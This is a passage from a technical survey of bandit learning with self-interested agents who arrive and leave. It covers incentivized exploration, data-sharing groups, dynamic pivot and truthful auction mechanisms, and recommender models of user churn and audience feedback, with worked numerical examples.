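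The term c_P grows with the difficulty of persuading agents to try an arm that looks poor, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of arms. One reason is that an agent will try an unpopular arm only if all the more popular ones may have done badly. If each of nine independent arms has a 50% chance of doing badly enough, the chance that all nine do is 1 in 512. Mansour and colleagues conjecture that such exponential growth is unavoidable.

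Agents must also trust the site to follow its stated policy and be able to work out what a recommendation implies. They must not learn earlier agents' results from another source. If the first visitor told the second that Old was worth 0.7, the second would refuse to try New. Agents who stay only briefly are less likely to share results, so although turnover removes their own reason to explore, it also helps the site give them another.

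Other methods rely less on agents' reasoning. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing each agent the actual results of a preselected subset of earlier agents. Separate groups see different histories, so unlucky results from an arm in one group do not discourage everyone from trying it. The method can still achieve the best possible asymptotic growth rate of regret.

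Lobel, Mani and Reed, in *Asymptotically Efficient Distributed Experimentation*, consider a planner who can only remove arms. The agents, such as doctors prescribing experimental drugs, stay throughout but care only about the immediate reward and see only their own results. Because these results differ by chance, the agents end up using different arms. The planner compares all their results and removes an arm once it is clearly worse, which forces the agents using it to try another. If no two arms have the same mean, a number of agents proportional to log T is enough for optimal regret. If the number of agents grows more slowly than log T, regret is linear whatever the planner removes.

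### Agents with different beliefs

The restaurant policy works only if the site knows what visitors believe. A second visitor who put New's expected reward at 0.35 instead of 0.4 would refuse the recommendation. Mansour and colleagues' algorithm needs only partial knowledge of these beliefs, but agents' beliefs must still be compatible with the planner's. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) drops this requirement. Agents may hold conflicting beliefs about the rewards, and the planner does not need to know any of them.

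The method uses swap regret, which measures how much more reward the agents could have earned if everyone who received a given recommendation had switched to some other arm. Suppose a site sends 400 of its 1,000 visitors to New, and those visitors would have earned 20 more in total at Old. Swap regret is then at least 20. A visitor sent to New who is equally likely to be any of those 400 would gain 0.05 on average by going to Old instead.

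If swap regret is zero for every possible sequence of rewards, a visitor who is unsure of their place in the arrival order cannot gain by ignoring the recommendation, whatever they believe about the restaurants. The argument requires this uncertainty because the guarantee is about the average visitor. It gives little assurance to someone who knows they are second, since the second visitor is the most likely to be testing New.

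Kremer and colleagues had already noticed that, in their model, agents who know only roughly when they arrive accept more exploration. If 1,000 visitors had no idea of their place in the order, the site could always send the second visitor to New, because only about one in 400 of the visitors sent there would be testing the restaurant. The rest would go because it had proved better. However, visitors then have a reason to find out their place, and a site that displays its number of reviews could reveal it.

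Ramalingam and colleagues make three assumptions about each agent's beliefs:

- **Arrival time.** The agent's possible places in the order cover a wide enough range. In their main example, the agent considers every place in a window of L consecutive rounds equally likely.
- **Plausible arms.** Every arm has at least a probability α of being the best by a margin of Δ.
- **Slow change.** Mean rewards change by at most ρ per round, with ρ small compared with 1/L.

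The second assumption ensures that no recommendation is too rare. If the site had sent only 25 visitors to New and they had lost the same total of 20, each would have lost 0.8 on average. When rewards change slowly, ordinary regret is close enough to swap regret that a standard bandit algorithm works.

The algorithm must have low regret on every window in which an agent might arrive. With bandit feedback, the regret bound that Ramalingam and colleagues use is of order √(KT log(KT)) on any window, however short. It therefore guarantees that regret per round vanishes only if the window length L grows faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. When it does, following recommendations is an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by deviating if everyone else complies.

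Ramalingam and colleagues describe this as uncertainty of roughly 500 places either way for the 113,495th customer. That figure describes how the requirement scales, but the theorem is much weaker at realistic sizes. With two arms, a million agents and a constant of 1, the regret bound for a window of 1,000 rounds is 5.4 per round, although no reward can exceed 1. Even if agents consider all million places equally likely, the theorem allows them to gain about 0.1 by deviating when α and Δ are both 0.1. A planner who knows the window length can use an algorithm designed for it, but may then lose the guarantee over the whole horizon.

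### How much a longer stay helps

In the restaurant example, visitors who stay four nights have enough reason to explore for their own benefit. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) ask whether this is still true when rewards are noisy. Each agent makes m consecutive choices between two arms, and each choice gives a reward of 0 or 1. Agents see the complete history, update their beliefs correctly and maximize their own result, which may be the total, the best or the worst of their m rewards. Choosing an arm has a small cost, and agents may skip rounds.

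Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any fixed m, agents have a positive probability of permanently abandoning the better arm after a limited number of tries. The agents' regret, averaged over the initial beliefs, is therefore linear. An agent tries an arm that looks worse only if good results could change its later choices. After enough early failures, even m − 1 successes in a row would not make the arm look better than its rival, so no agent has a reason to test it.

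A simplified version shows how learning depends on m. Suppose agents know that arm 1 has a mean of 0.6 but consider every mean between 0 and 1 equally likely for arm 2. They want the largest total reward, and nothing is deducted for choosing an arm. Agents with fewer than four rounds never try arm 2. Agents with ten rounds do, but if the first try fails, arm 2's expected mean drops to 1/3. Trying it again would reduce the expected reward in that round by 0.267. Even if that try revealed arm 2's exact mean, the knowledge would add only 0.192 to the expected reward over the other nine rounds, so nobody tries arm 2 again.

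The same calculation for longer stays gives the following figures when arm 2's true mean is 0.7:

| Rounds per agent | Early failures that end all testing | Chance of abandoning arm 2, at least | Expected loss over a million rounds, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30% | 30,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 2.7% | 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 0.02% | 22 |

Regret is linear in every row, but the loss becomes very small when agents stay for thousands of rounds. The number of failures needed to abandon arm 2 grows only with the logarithm of m, so the chance of abandoning it in this example falls roughly as a power of m. Banihashem and colleagues' general lower bound falls exponentially with m, and they leave open how the true probability behaves.

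Agents do learn which arm is better if they care only about their best reward, cannot skip rounds and break ties at random. An agent who has already had a success gains nothing from the remaining rounds, so it chooses arms at random and unintentionally produces useful data. Banihashem and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents differ so much that their selfish choices test the arms well enough. Differences between agents can therefore help when agents choose for themselves, even though they increased regret under a common-arm rule.

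### Sharing the work among agents who stay

Agents who stay for the whole horizon have a reason to explore, but each would prefer the others to do it. In the earlier example, the 100 agents who pooled their data had a regret bound of 747 over 10,000 rounds, or about 7.5 per agent. An agent can avoid most of its share by using the others' results without testing any arms itself. This is called free riding, and if every agent does it, nobody explores.

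Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, use access to data as the incentive. Without such a mechanism, one possible equilibrium is that every agent learns alone and shares nothing. In another, one agent explores and publishes its results while the rest free-ride. Under their mechanism, CAOS, each round has the following steps:

1. Each agent compares its expected future reward from continuing to cooperate with the reward from learning alone. If cooperation is no better, the agent leaves the group for good.
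2. The remaining agents choose the arms that a group algorithm assigns to them.
3. They reveal which arms they chose. The group excludes anyone who disobeyed.
4. The others share their rewards and pass on everything they receive, so that all of them have the same information.

The order of the last two steps matters. If agents shared rewards first, one of them could choose the arm that looked best, collect the others' test results and leave.

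Exclusion is a strong threat because a lone agent has to do all its own exploring. In the example, its regret bound would be about 737 instead of 7.5. Barnea and colleagues prove that following CAOS is a Nash equilibrium. If the group algorithm gives all m agents the same arm in each round, no agent's regret is higher than under full cooperation. With UCB, each agent's regret is of order K log T/(mΔ) + K.

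A group can break up if one agent has to do most of the exploring. Suppose ten agents would each have a regret of 100 if they learned alone. A group algorithm picks one at random to do most of the exploring, with a regret of 200, while the other nine have about 22 each. The average regret falls to about 40, but the chosen agent would do better alone, so it leaves. The algorithm then picks another, which also leaves, and eventually everyone learns alone. For algorithms that assign different arms to different agents, Barnea and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee based on the worst-off agent in each round.

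CAOS relies on the same m agents taking part from the first round to the last. They share the same initial beliefs and face the same rewards. An agent can stop cooperating, but it then keeps playing alone. Agents can verify each other's actions and rewards, so an agent can withhold a result but cannot invent one.

Departures weaken the threat of exclusion. Suppose exploring now reduces an agent's reward by 0.1, and the group's data are worth 0.01 to it in each later round. The agent has no reason to explore if it expects to leave within ten rounds. CAOS accounts for the end of the horizon, which comes at the same time for every agent. In an open system, the group would also have to estimate when each agent will leave.

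Newcomers who receive all the group's records on arrival may have little left to learn, so they can ignore the group's instructions without losing much. Cooperative learners share these records to reduce the losses from turnover, but in doing so they give up their means of making newcomers contribute. The group could release its records gradually as newcomers do their share, although newcomers would then make worse choices at first.

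### When the group's arm is not the agent's own

Self-interest causes a further problem when agents' rewards differ, because using a common arm can lower some agents' rewards without adding to the group's regret. In the chain of shops, the third shop gets 0.1 less reward a day from layout A than from B. An independent owner of that shop would have reason to use B secretly, misreport the shop's estimates or leave the chain.

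Xu's theorems allow any pattern of departures but do not count the reward lost when an agent leaves. Before the fourth shop opens, the chain earns 1.7 a day. If the third shop left, the total would fall to 1.2, but A's average lead would rise from 0.033 to 0.1 because both remaining shops prefer A. The conditions for a stable regime would then be easier to meet, even though the group's own rule had driven a member away.

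The main results so far treat self-interest as follows:

| Result | What agents must do | Does it allow for self-interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Klabjan's open group | Explore for the group and share all results | No |
| Agent-Wise Global-UCB | Report honestly and use the common arm | No |
| Xu's manifold method | Describe themselves honestly and use the arms assigned to them | No |
| Dynamic Musical Chairs and ACE | Follow the rule even on a worse channel | No |
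| DEEM | Accept the jobs the platform assigns | No |
| Lykouris and colleagues' games | Learn for their own benefit | Yes, if stays are long enough |
| Kremer and colleagues; Mansour and colleagues | Follow recommendations that serve their interests | Yes, for agents who act once |
| Ramalingam and colleagues | Follow recommendations | Approximately, if agents are unsure of their place |
| Barnea and colleagues | Explore and share results | Yes, if nobody arrives or leaves |

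The methods in the last three rows cannot simply be added to Agent-Wise Global-UCB. When agents' rewards are unrelated, the third shop cannot learn about its own rewards from other agents' data, so it loses nothing if the group excludes it from those data. A recommendation cannot persuade it either once it can see from its own records that B is better. The group would have to offer something else, such as payments.

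The planner could also stop requiring the same arm for every agent. Mansour and colleagues' conversion method also works when agents differ in characteristics that both they and the planner can observe. The planner can then recommend a different arm to each kind of agent. In the chain, the third shop could use B while the other two used A, and no shop would have a reason to deviate.

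## Can payments keep agents honest as they come and go?

Payments can influence agents that recommendations cannot persuade, such as the third shop in the chain. If the chain charges each shop for the losses its reports impose on the others, a shop that lies to get its preferred layout may pay more than it gains. Economists call the study of such rules mechanism design. Its classic results assume that everyone is present when the group decides, so agents cannot gain by choosing when to arrive.

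### What an agent can misreport

In an open system, an agent can misreport its rewards, its arrival time and its departure time. Parkes (2007), in *Online Mechanisms*, assumes that nobody can claim to have arrived early, because before arriving an agent does not know its own rewards or does not know about the mechanism. But it can wait before announcing itself. In his main example, Jane sells ice cream and can make one cone an hour, which melts if nobody buys it. Three people each want one cone:

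| Buyer | Present in | Value of a cone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hours 1 and 2 | 100 |
| 2 | Hours 1 and 2 | 80 |
| 3 | Hour 2 only | 60 |

Each hour, Jane sells one cone to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. In a single auction, nobody gains by lying, because the winner's own bid does not affect the price. But over two hours, a buyer can choose which rivals to face by waiting. If everyone is honest, buyer 1 pays 80 in hour 1 and buyer 2 pays 60 in hour 2. If buyer 1 stays away until hour 2, buyer 2 gets the first cone for nothing and buyer 1 pays only 60 for the second.

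Buyer 1 pays 20 less by delaying, and Jane's income falls from 140 to 60. The delay can also waste value: if buyer 3 valued a cone at 150, the cones would go to buyers 2 and 3, for a total value of 230 instead of the 250 that honest bidding would have achieved.

Agents can also gain by lying about their departure. In another of Parkes's examples, an agent values an item at 1, and the seller wants to offer it for 0.99 only to agents who stay for two rounds. If agents only have to state how long they will stay, one who is about to leave can claim to be staying and buy the item at that price. The seller can prevent this by charging 3 in the first round and refunding 2.01 to anyone who sends a message in the second. More generally, a mechanism can require a "heartbeat" message in every round of an agent's claimed stay. This exposes agents who claim to stay longer than they do, but not those who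 pretend to leave early.

*Online Housing Market* (2025) defines separate conditions for rules under which agents cannot gain by arriving late, by leaving early, or by doing either.

### Charging agents for their effect on others

Under the pivot mechanism, a planner chooses the option with the highest total reported reward and charges each agent the amount by which that agent's presence lowers the others' total. When the fourth shop opens and moves the chain from A to B, the other three shops' total falls from 1.7 to 1.6 a day. The fourth shop therefore pays 0.1 a day, much less than the 0.7 it gains from the switch. Before the fourth shop opens, the third could get layout B by exaggerating how well B suits it. But the other two would then lose 0.2 a day between them, so the third would pay 0.2 a day to gain 0.1.

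When agents are still learning their rewards, the choice in one round also affects what they know in the next. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend the payment rule to this case. Let W be the highest expected total reward that the planner can achieve from now on, with later rewards discounted. Let W₋ᵢ be the highest total for everyone except agent i if the planner ignored agent i. The difference is agent i's marginal contribution:

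Mᵢ = W − W₋ᵢ.

In each round, agent i's payment equals the reward that the others lose in that round because of agent i, plus the expected future reward that they lose because of that round's choice. These payments leave the agent with an expected net reward of Mᵢ. The agent cannot change W₋ᵢ, so its best option is to help the planner achieve W, and a false report cannot improve the planner's choice.

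### A machine shared for two days

Suppose two laboratories want the same machine on each of two days, and there is no discounting. Lab 1 has never used it. A day's use is worth 1 to lab 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, and lab 1 would learn which after one day of use. Lab 2 knows that a day's use is worth 0.5 to it.

- If lab 1 goes first, day 1 has an expected value of 0.4. On day 2, the machine goes to lab 1 if it was useful there and to lab 2 if not, for an expected 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The total is 1.1.
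- If lab 2 goes first, lab 1 still has an expected value of only 0.4 on day 2, so lab 2 keeps the machine. The total is 1.0.

The planner lets lab 1 go first. This costs lab 2 0.5 on day 1 but nothing on day 2, because the machine could still go to lab 2 then. Lab 1 therefore pays 0.5 on day 1, which is 0.1 more than its expected reward for the day. If the machine proves useful, lab 1 pays another 0.5 to keep it on day 2, for a net gain of 0.5. Otherwise lab 2 takes over and pays nothing, since lab 1 has no use for the machine. Lab 1's expected net reward is −0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals its marginal contribution of 1.1 − 1.0.

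The payment also makes lab 1 explore exactly when the planner would want it to. If its chance of success were q instead of 0.4, going first would bring it an expected q − 0.5 + 0.5q, which is positive only if q is above 1/3. The two labs' total expected reward is also higher with lab 1 going first only above that threshold. A lab with a lower chance would therefore expect to lose by exaggerating it in order to go first.

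Now suppose that lab 1 leaves after day 1 with probability r. Letting it go first then yields an expected total of 1.1 − 0.2r, so the planner should do so only if r is below one half. Lab 1's own expected gain is 0.1 − 0.2r, which is also positive only if r is below one half. If lab 1 knows that it will leave, it would lose by pretending to stay, because it would pay 0.5 for a day worth 0.4.

### What the mechanism guarantees and assumes

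Bergemann and Välimäki prove that, after any history, an agent does best by reporting truthfully if the others do, even if it knows their current information. No agent gains by opting out, and no payment is negative, so the planner needs no outside money. An agent that can no longer affect any decision neither pays nor receives money. This helps in an open system, where it may be hard to collect money from someone who has left. If agents' possible preferences are varied enough, no other efficient mechanism has these truthfulness, participation and exit properties.

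But the participation guarantee does not solve the third shop's problem. It ensures only that an agent is no worse off staying than it would be if the planner did what is best for the others and the agent got whatever reward that choice gave it. An independent shop could leave and get 0.6 a day from B instead of 0.5 from A. The mechanism charges the shop nothing for staying, but would have to pay it at least 0.1 a day to keep it.

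The budget can also fail to balance when agents bring something that the others need. *Dynamic mechanism design* (2021) applies the same payments to trade between a buyer and a seller. If the item is worth 0.7 to the buyer and 0.3 to the seller, trade creates a gain of 0.4. Each agent must receive that whole gain, because excluding either one prevents the trade, so the planner loses 0.4 every time they trade. The paper's remedy is an entry fee. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes an alternative by Athey and Segal that balances the budget in every period. However, according to Bergemann and Välimäki, its conditions for voluntary participation involve patient agents, which makes it less suitable for agents who stay only briefly.

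The guarantees also rely on the strong assumptions that everyone knows the probabilities with which rewards and beliefs change, and that one agent's information is statistically independent of another's. Independence is plausible when agents' rewards are unrelated, but it fails for shops whose rewards all depend on the share of tourists, because one shop's results then change what the planner believes about the others.

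The planner must also find the exact optimum. Suppose the planner in the laboratory example always gives the machine to the lab with the higher expected reward for that day, so Lab 2 gets it on both days. Lab 1 could then claim a 60% chance of success, pay 0.5 to go first and gain an expected 0.1. Lab 1 gains because its lie corrects the planner's mistake, so an approximately optimal rule such as UCB cannot simply replace the optimum in this mechanism.

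### When the population changes

Parkes and Singh (2003), in *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, had already introduced payments of this kind for agents who arrive and depart, such as café customers who want a wireless channel for ten minutes. Each agent reports its arrival, departure and values once. The planner knows the distribution from which future agents come and calculates the best policy for the whole sequence. The agent's payment is

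reported value of what it gets − (V with the agent − V without it),

where V is the expected total value from the agent's reported arrival onwards. The agent pays as soon as the planner has made all the decisions that affect it.

This removes the gain from delay in Jane's shop. Suppose Jane knows that buyer 3 comes with probability one half. The expected total is 180 with buyer 1 present from the start and 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 110 without buyer 1. Buyer 1 therefore adds 70 to the total and pays 100 − 70 = 30. By waiting until hour 2, buyer 1 would pay 60 if buyer 3 has come and nothing otherwise, which is also 30 on average.

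The planner must be able to postpone decisions. If it had to commit as soon as an agent arrived, even when waiting would be better, a patient agent could gain by hiding until the right moment. Parkes and Singh also require each arrival to raise the expected total, which a new robot would fail to do in their example by blocking the others' way. Without this condition, agents may not want to take part. Truth-telling is an equilibrium only in expectation, because false reports from other agents make the planner's model wrong.

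In Parkes and Singh's model, agents know their values on arrival. Bergemann and Välimäki let values change and represent absence as an inactive state, in which the agent gets no reward from any choice. Each agent privately observes when it enters or leaves this state, so hiding an arrival is one way of misreporting the agent's state.

Charging inactive agents is difficult in practice. If the planner keeps a machine free for an agent it expects tomorrow, the others are already worse off because of that agent, but nobody can bill it yet. Parkes and Singh avoid this problem by starting each agent's account at its reported arrival. Until then, the agent counts only as part of the distribution of possible newcomers.

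*Efficient Mechanisms with Dynamic Populations and Dynamic Types* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2010) allows both the population and the agents' types to change. Agents may be temporarily out of reach, when they can neither report nor pay, and arrival and departure are special cases of this. The planner uses the model and an agent's last report to calculate the probabilities of its current state, and acts on those. If lab 1 tried the machine on day 1 and could not be reached on day 2, the planner would still put lab 1's chance of success at 0.4 and give the machine to lab 2. Payments can wait until an agent returns, because delay does not affect incentives if the payments keep the same present value. This fails if the agent can leave permanently without paying what it owes.

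*Auctions with Dynamic Populations* (Said, 2012) also proves that a dynamic mechanism of this type is efficient and truthful when buyers arrive at random. All these results require the planner to know the probabilities in advance.

### Truthful mechanisms that have to learn

Without that knowledge, the planner cannot calculate W or W₋ᵢ. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008) study this problem for online advertising in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it, but nobody knows how often users click on each advertisement. The mechanism shows one advertisement per round. It must make truthful bidding each advertiser's best choice, whatever the other bids are and whichever users click.

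The difficulty is setting the payments, because the right price depends on how many clicks an advertiser would have received with a lower bid. Under a rule like UCB, a lower bid would have led the mechanism to show other advertisements in some rounds, and nobody knows whether users would have clicked on them.

Separating exploration from exploitation solves this problem. The mechanism first shows every advertisement equally often, regardless of the bids. Suppose users click on advertisement 1 in 10% of these rounds and on advertisement 2 in 20%, and the bids per click are 1.00 and 0.40. Advertisement 1 has the higher expected value per display, at 0.10 against 0.08, so it is shown in all the remaining rounds. Its advertiser would have won with any bid above 0.80, and so pays 0.80 per click. Clicks during exploration are free because the bids could not have affected them.

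For two advertisers, Babaioff and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, every deterministic truthful mechanism must separate the two activities in this way. It must ignore the bids in any round whose outcome can influence later choices. With k advertisers, such mechanisms have worst-case regret of at least order k^(1/3) T^(2/3), and the simple mechanism above matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. For more than two advertisers, the lower bound needs a further condition on how one advertiser's bid can affect the display of the others' ads.

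Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000. A mechanism with worst-case regret of order T^(2/3) has regret of almost the same order even when the gap between the advertisers is large and stays fixed as T grows, whereas UCB's regret then grows only as log T.

*A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (2017) avoids this bound by using a definition of regret that ignores losses from gaps smaller than a threshold the designer chooses. A testing period of order log T is then long enough.

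Randomization removes the difference more generally. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) shows how to convert any allocation rule in which a higher bid never reduces an advertiser's expected clicks into a truthful mechanism. With a small probability, the mechanism replaces a bid with a lower random one and gives the advertiser a large rebate. Because the lower bid is used in the actual run, the mechanism does not have to reconstruct what would have happened under it. The expected payment is correct, and regret is of order √T, as it is for a learner facing no strategic behaviour.

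The disadvantage is that payments vary greatly. If the mechanism lowers a bid 1% of the time, an advertiser usually pays its full bid for every click but occasionally receives a rebate of 100 times that charge. An advertiser running one short campaign is unlikely to receive one. More frequent rebates would be smaller but would distort more of the allocation.

### Do these mechanisms allow arrivals and departures?

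In both papers, all advertisers bid before the first round and pay after the last, so nobody arrives or leaves. The mechanism could restart for a new group every L rounds, but for any fixed L, regret would then grow linearly in T. It would be of order T/L^(1/3) in the deterministic case and T/√L in the randomized one. With L = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the losses are about 0.10 and 0.03 per round.

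Open entry would also create a new way to cheat. Since clicks during exploration are free, an advertiser could leave when its exploration period ends and return under another name to get more free clicks. If each period gives an advertisement 1,000 displays, users click on 10% of them and a click is worth 0.50 to the advertiser, every new identity is worth 50. Charging for entry would discourage this, but would also deter honest newcomers who do not yet know how often users will click.

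*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a mechanism that learns the model needed for dynamic pivot payments as it runs. If the horizon T is known, regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, for total welfare and for the seller and bidders separately. Truthfulness and voluntary participation hold only approximately, and the paper assumes that bidders stay indefinitely.

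*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) instead proposes a mechanism that learns what agents believe. In each period, it sets payments that make honesty an agent's best choice if their beliefs are within a margin of the current estimate. A wider margin costs more, but the margin shrinks as data accumulate, so total regret for N agents who stay for all T periods is of order N√T, up to logarithmic factors. A newcomer with unfamiliar beliefs would need a wide margin again, so constant turnover would keep these costs from falling.

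In *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (2025), users arrive over time, and each has private characteristics that affect which arm is best. The mechanism starts from the probabilities that Thompson sampling would give each arm, then changes them as little as possible to ensure that no user gains by reporting someone else's characteristics. Users don't choose when they arrive, so the mechanism does not have to deter them from waiting. *Online Housing Market* covers strategic arrival and departure, but not learning unknown rewards.

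Approximate truthfulness may also be too weak for short stays. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins point out that even small gains can make lying rational, and that agents who expect others to lie may have more reason to lie themselves. Suppose a mechanism limits an agent's total gain from lying to T^(2/3), or 10,000 over a million rounds. For an agent who stays throughout, this is only 0.01 per round. An agent who stays for 1,000 rounds, with rewards of at most 1, could not gain 10,000 anyway, so the limit does nothing to discourage it from lying.

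## What if the platform's own choices decide who arrives and who leaves?

Most of the results so far treat turnover as given. But on a video service, a poor recommendation can drive a viewer away, and satisfied viewers may attract others with similar tastes. The platform's choices affect both its future rewards and whose data it can learn from. As the example of the third shop showed, Xu's dynamic regret does not count the reward lost when an agent leaves, so models in which the platform's choices affect turnover need other benchmarks.

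### When a poor recommendation makes a user leave

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a platform that serves T users one after another, recommending categories of content (the arms) to each user until that user leaves. The user clicks on a recommendation with probability P, in which case the platform earns 1 and the user stays for another recommendation. A user who does not click leaves for good with probability Λ. Both probabilities depend on the category and the user's type, and the platform knows neither the probabilities nor the type.

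If all users are of the same type, a user who always sees the same category leaves after each recommendation with probability Λ(1 − P). The average stay is therefore 1/(Λ(1 − P)) recommendations, and the expected number of clicks is

P / (Λ(1 − P)).

For example, a news site might choose between sensational headlines and useful articles:

| | Headlines | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click, P | 0.6 | 0.5 |
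| Chance of leaving after not clicking, Λ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of leaving after each recommendation | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Average number of recommendations per user | 5 | 20 |
| Average clicks per user | 3 | 10 |

Headlines get more clicks per recommendation, but they drive users away. A standard UCB rule that counted each recommendation as one round would settle on headlines and lose about seven clicks per user.

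Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that, when there is only one type of user, the best policy is to always recommend the category with the highest value of the formula above. Their algorithm finds this category by treating each user's whole stay as a single pull, with the total number of clicks as the reward. This total has no upper limit, so the usual confidence bounds do not apply. But very long stays are exponentially rare, so a UCB rule with wider bounds for the first few users still works. Its regret is at most of order √(KT log T) + K log T, where T is the number of users.

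In the theorem, the width of these bounds depends only on a limit on the click rates. By the paper's own lemma, it should also depend on Λ, because stays become longer and more variable when dissatisfied users rarely leave.

### Learning a user's type from clicks

When users differ, each click gives the platform evidence about the current user's type. Ben-Porat and colleagues solve the case of two types and two categories, in which users leave the first time they do not click. Let X be the type with the highest click rate of all, for category 1, and let Y be the other type. The best policy then takes one of three forms:

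- **Both types prefer category 1.** The platform always recommends it.
- **Y users prefer category 2 and click on it more than X users do.** The platform should use one category throughout. A click on either category makes it more likely that the user belongs to the type that likes it more, which strengthens the case for recommending it again.
- **Y users prefer category 2, but X users click on it even more often.** The platform may do best by starting with category 2 and switching to category 1. Each click on category 2 makes it more likely that the user is an X, who would prefer category 1.

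In the paper's example of the last case, 40% of users are type X, with click rates of 0.5 for category 1 and 0.4 for category 2. The other 60% are type Y, with rates of 0.28 and 0.39. The platform should switch categories after six clicks, so using either one throughout leads to linear regret. But fewer than one user in 250 stays that long, and switching gains only about 17 clicks per million users. A regret bound of order √T, even with a constant of 1, is 1,000 clicks for a million users and falls below this linear loss only after more than three billion users.

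The platform does not know the click rates, so it has to learn when to switch. Since few users stay long, it needs to test only about log T switching points. Treating each point as an arm gives regret of order √T log T. The paper leaves open how to learn with more than two categories, or with users who sometimes stay after not clicking.

Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, allow any number of user types and categories. They assume the platform knows each type's preferences but cannot identify individual users, for example because of privacy rules. They prove that, for a broad class of preferences, the best policy stops exploring after a finite number of recommendations and settles on one category.

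One of their examples has two equally common types, and users again leave after their first dislike:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that type 1 likes it | 95% | 79% |
| Chance that type 2 likes it | 10% | 81% |
| Chance that a new user likes it | 52.5% | 80% |
| Average likes per user if always recommended | 9.55 | 4.01 |

A platform that considered only the next recommendation would always choose category 2. The best policy is to always choose category 1, which more than doubles the average number of likes. All of this gain comes from type 1, whose average rises from 3.8 likes to 19, while type 2's falls from 4.3 to 0.1. Keinan and Ben-Porat call the overall average "social welfare", but maximizing it here makes half the users much worse off.

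### How departures distort the data

In this example, type 1 makes up 99% of the users who remain after two recommendations of category 1. About 94% of them would like a third, compared with 52.5% of new users. A survey of current users would therefore greatly overstate the category's appeal.

The platform's full log would also be misleading. If the platform always recommended category 1, each user would give 9.55 likes on average and exactly one dislike, so 91% of recommendations would be liked, compared with 80% for category 2. The log ranks these two policies correctly because every user leaves after one dislike. On the news site, where some dissatisfied users stay, the log would show click rates of 60% for headlines and 50% for articles, making the worse policy look better. Showing each category once to new users would not give the right answer in either case.

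To compare policies reliably, a platform can try each one on new users and count their clicks until they leave, as Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm does. This is slow if users stay for months. In the model, each user leaves before the next arrives, but a real platform serves many users at once, so it would have to choose policies for newcomers before it knew the results for earlier users.

### When satisfied users attract more like them

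*Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018) studies how a platform's choices affect who arrives. For example, a news site that publishes popular liberal articles tends to attract more liberal readers. In the model, one user arrives per round, sees one arm and leaves. The user likes only some of the arms, and the platform cannot see which. An arm the user likes gives a reward of 1 with probability μ, and any other arm gives no reward.

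The probability that the next user likes arm a is

N_a^α / Σ N_b^α,

where N_a is the total reward from arm a so far plus a constant for its initial popularity, and the sum runs over all arms. The parameter α sets how strongly past success attracts similar users. If α is zero, past rewards have no effect and the problem is an ordinary bandit.

In an example with two arms, μ is 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2, each arm has an initial popularity of 1, and α = 1. At first, half of all users like each arm. If arm 2 earns nine rewards before arm 1 earns any, only one user in 11 will like arm 1. Arm 1's expected reward is then 0.05, compared with 0.27 for arm 2, so the better arm looks much worse. Yet a platform that always chose arm 1 would gradually attract users who liked it and earn nearly 0.5 per round.

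UCB cannot reliably recover from such a start. In t rounds, it tries an arm that looks poor only about log t times, while users who like that arm become rarer as the other arm collects rewards. If arm 1 has earned nothing by round 10,000, about one user in 3,000 likes it. With the UCB settings that Shah and colleagues simulate, arm 1 then has only about a 1% chance of ever earning a reward. They prove that, for any α above zero, UCB has a positive probability of never getting a reward from the best arm, which makes its expected regret linear.

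Testing arms at random for a fixed period does not solve the problem, because an arm that does well early can still build a large audience before testing ends. Balanced Exploration instead keeps the audiences about equal:

1. **Test.** In each round, choose the arm with the lowest total reward so far. Continue until every arm has earned at least n rewards, where n is slightly larger than log T.
2. **Commit.** Choose the arm that needed the fewest pulls to earn its rewards, and use it for all remaining rounds.

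An unlucky arm therefore gets more chances. For the two arms above and 30,000 rounds, the simulated settings make n about 48. Half of all users like each arm during testing, so arm 1 needs about 190 pulls and arm 2 about 320. Testing loses about 160 in reward compared with earning 0.5 in every round. The platform loses about another 280 after committing to arm 1, because users who like only arm 2 keep arriving for a while. The total loss is about 3% of the possible reward.

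This second loss explains how regret grows. When testing ends, both arms have about n rewards. The k-th further reward from the chosen arm then takes extra rounds in proportion to (n/(n + k))^α. For α = 1, these add up to about n log T, which is roughly (log T)². Shah and colleagues give the following rates:

| Strength α | Optimal regret | UCB | Random testing, then committing |
|---|---|---|---|
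| 0 | log T | log T | log T |
| Between 0 and 1 | T^(1−α) (log T)^α | Linear | At least T^(1−α) (log T)^(α/(1−α)) |
| 1 | (log T)² | Linear | At least a power of T |
| Above 1 | (log T)^α | Linear | Linear |

Ignoring constants, the optimal rate gives regret of about 3,700 over a million rounds for α = 1/2 and 191 for α = 1. Regret can be larger when the effect is weaker because the platform takes longer to attract users who like its chosen arm.

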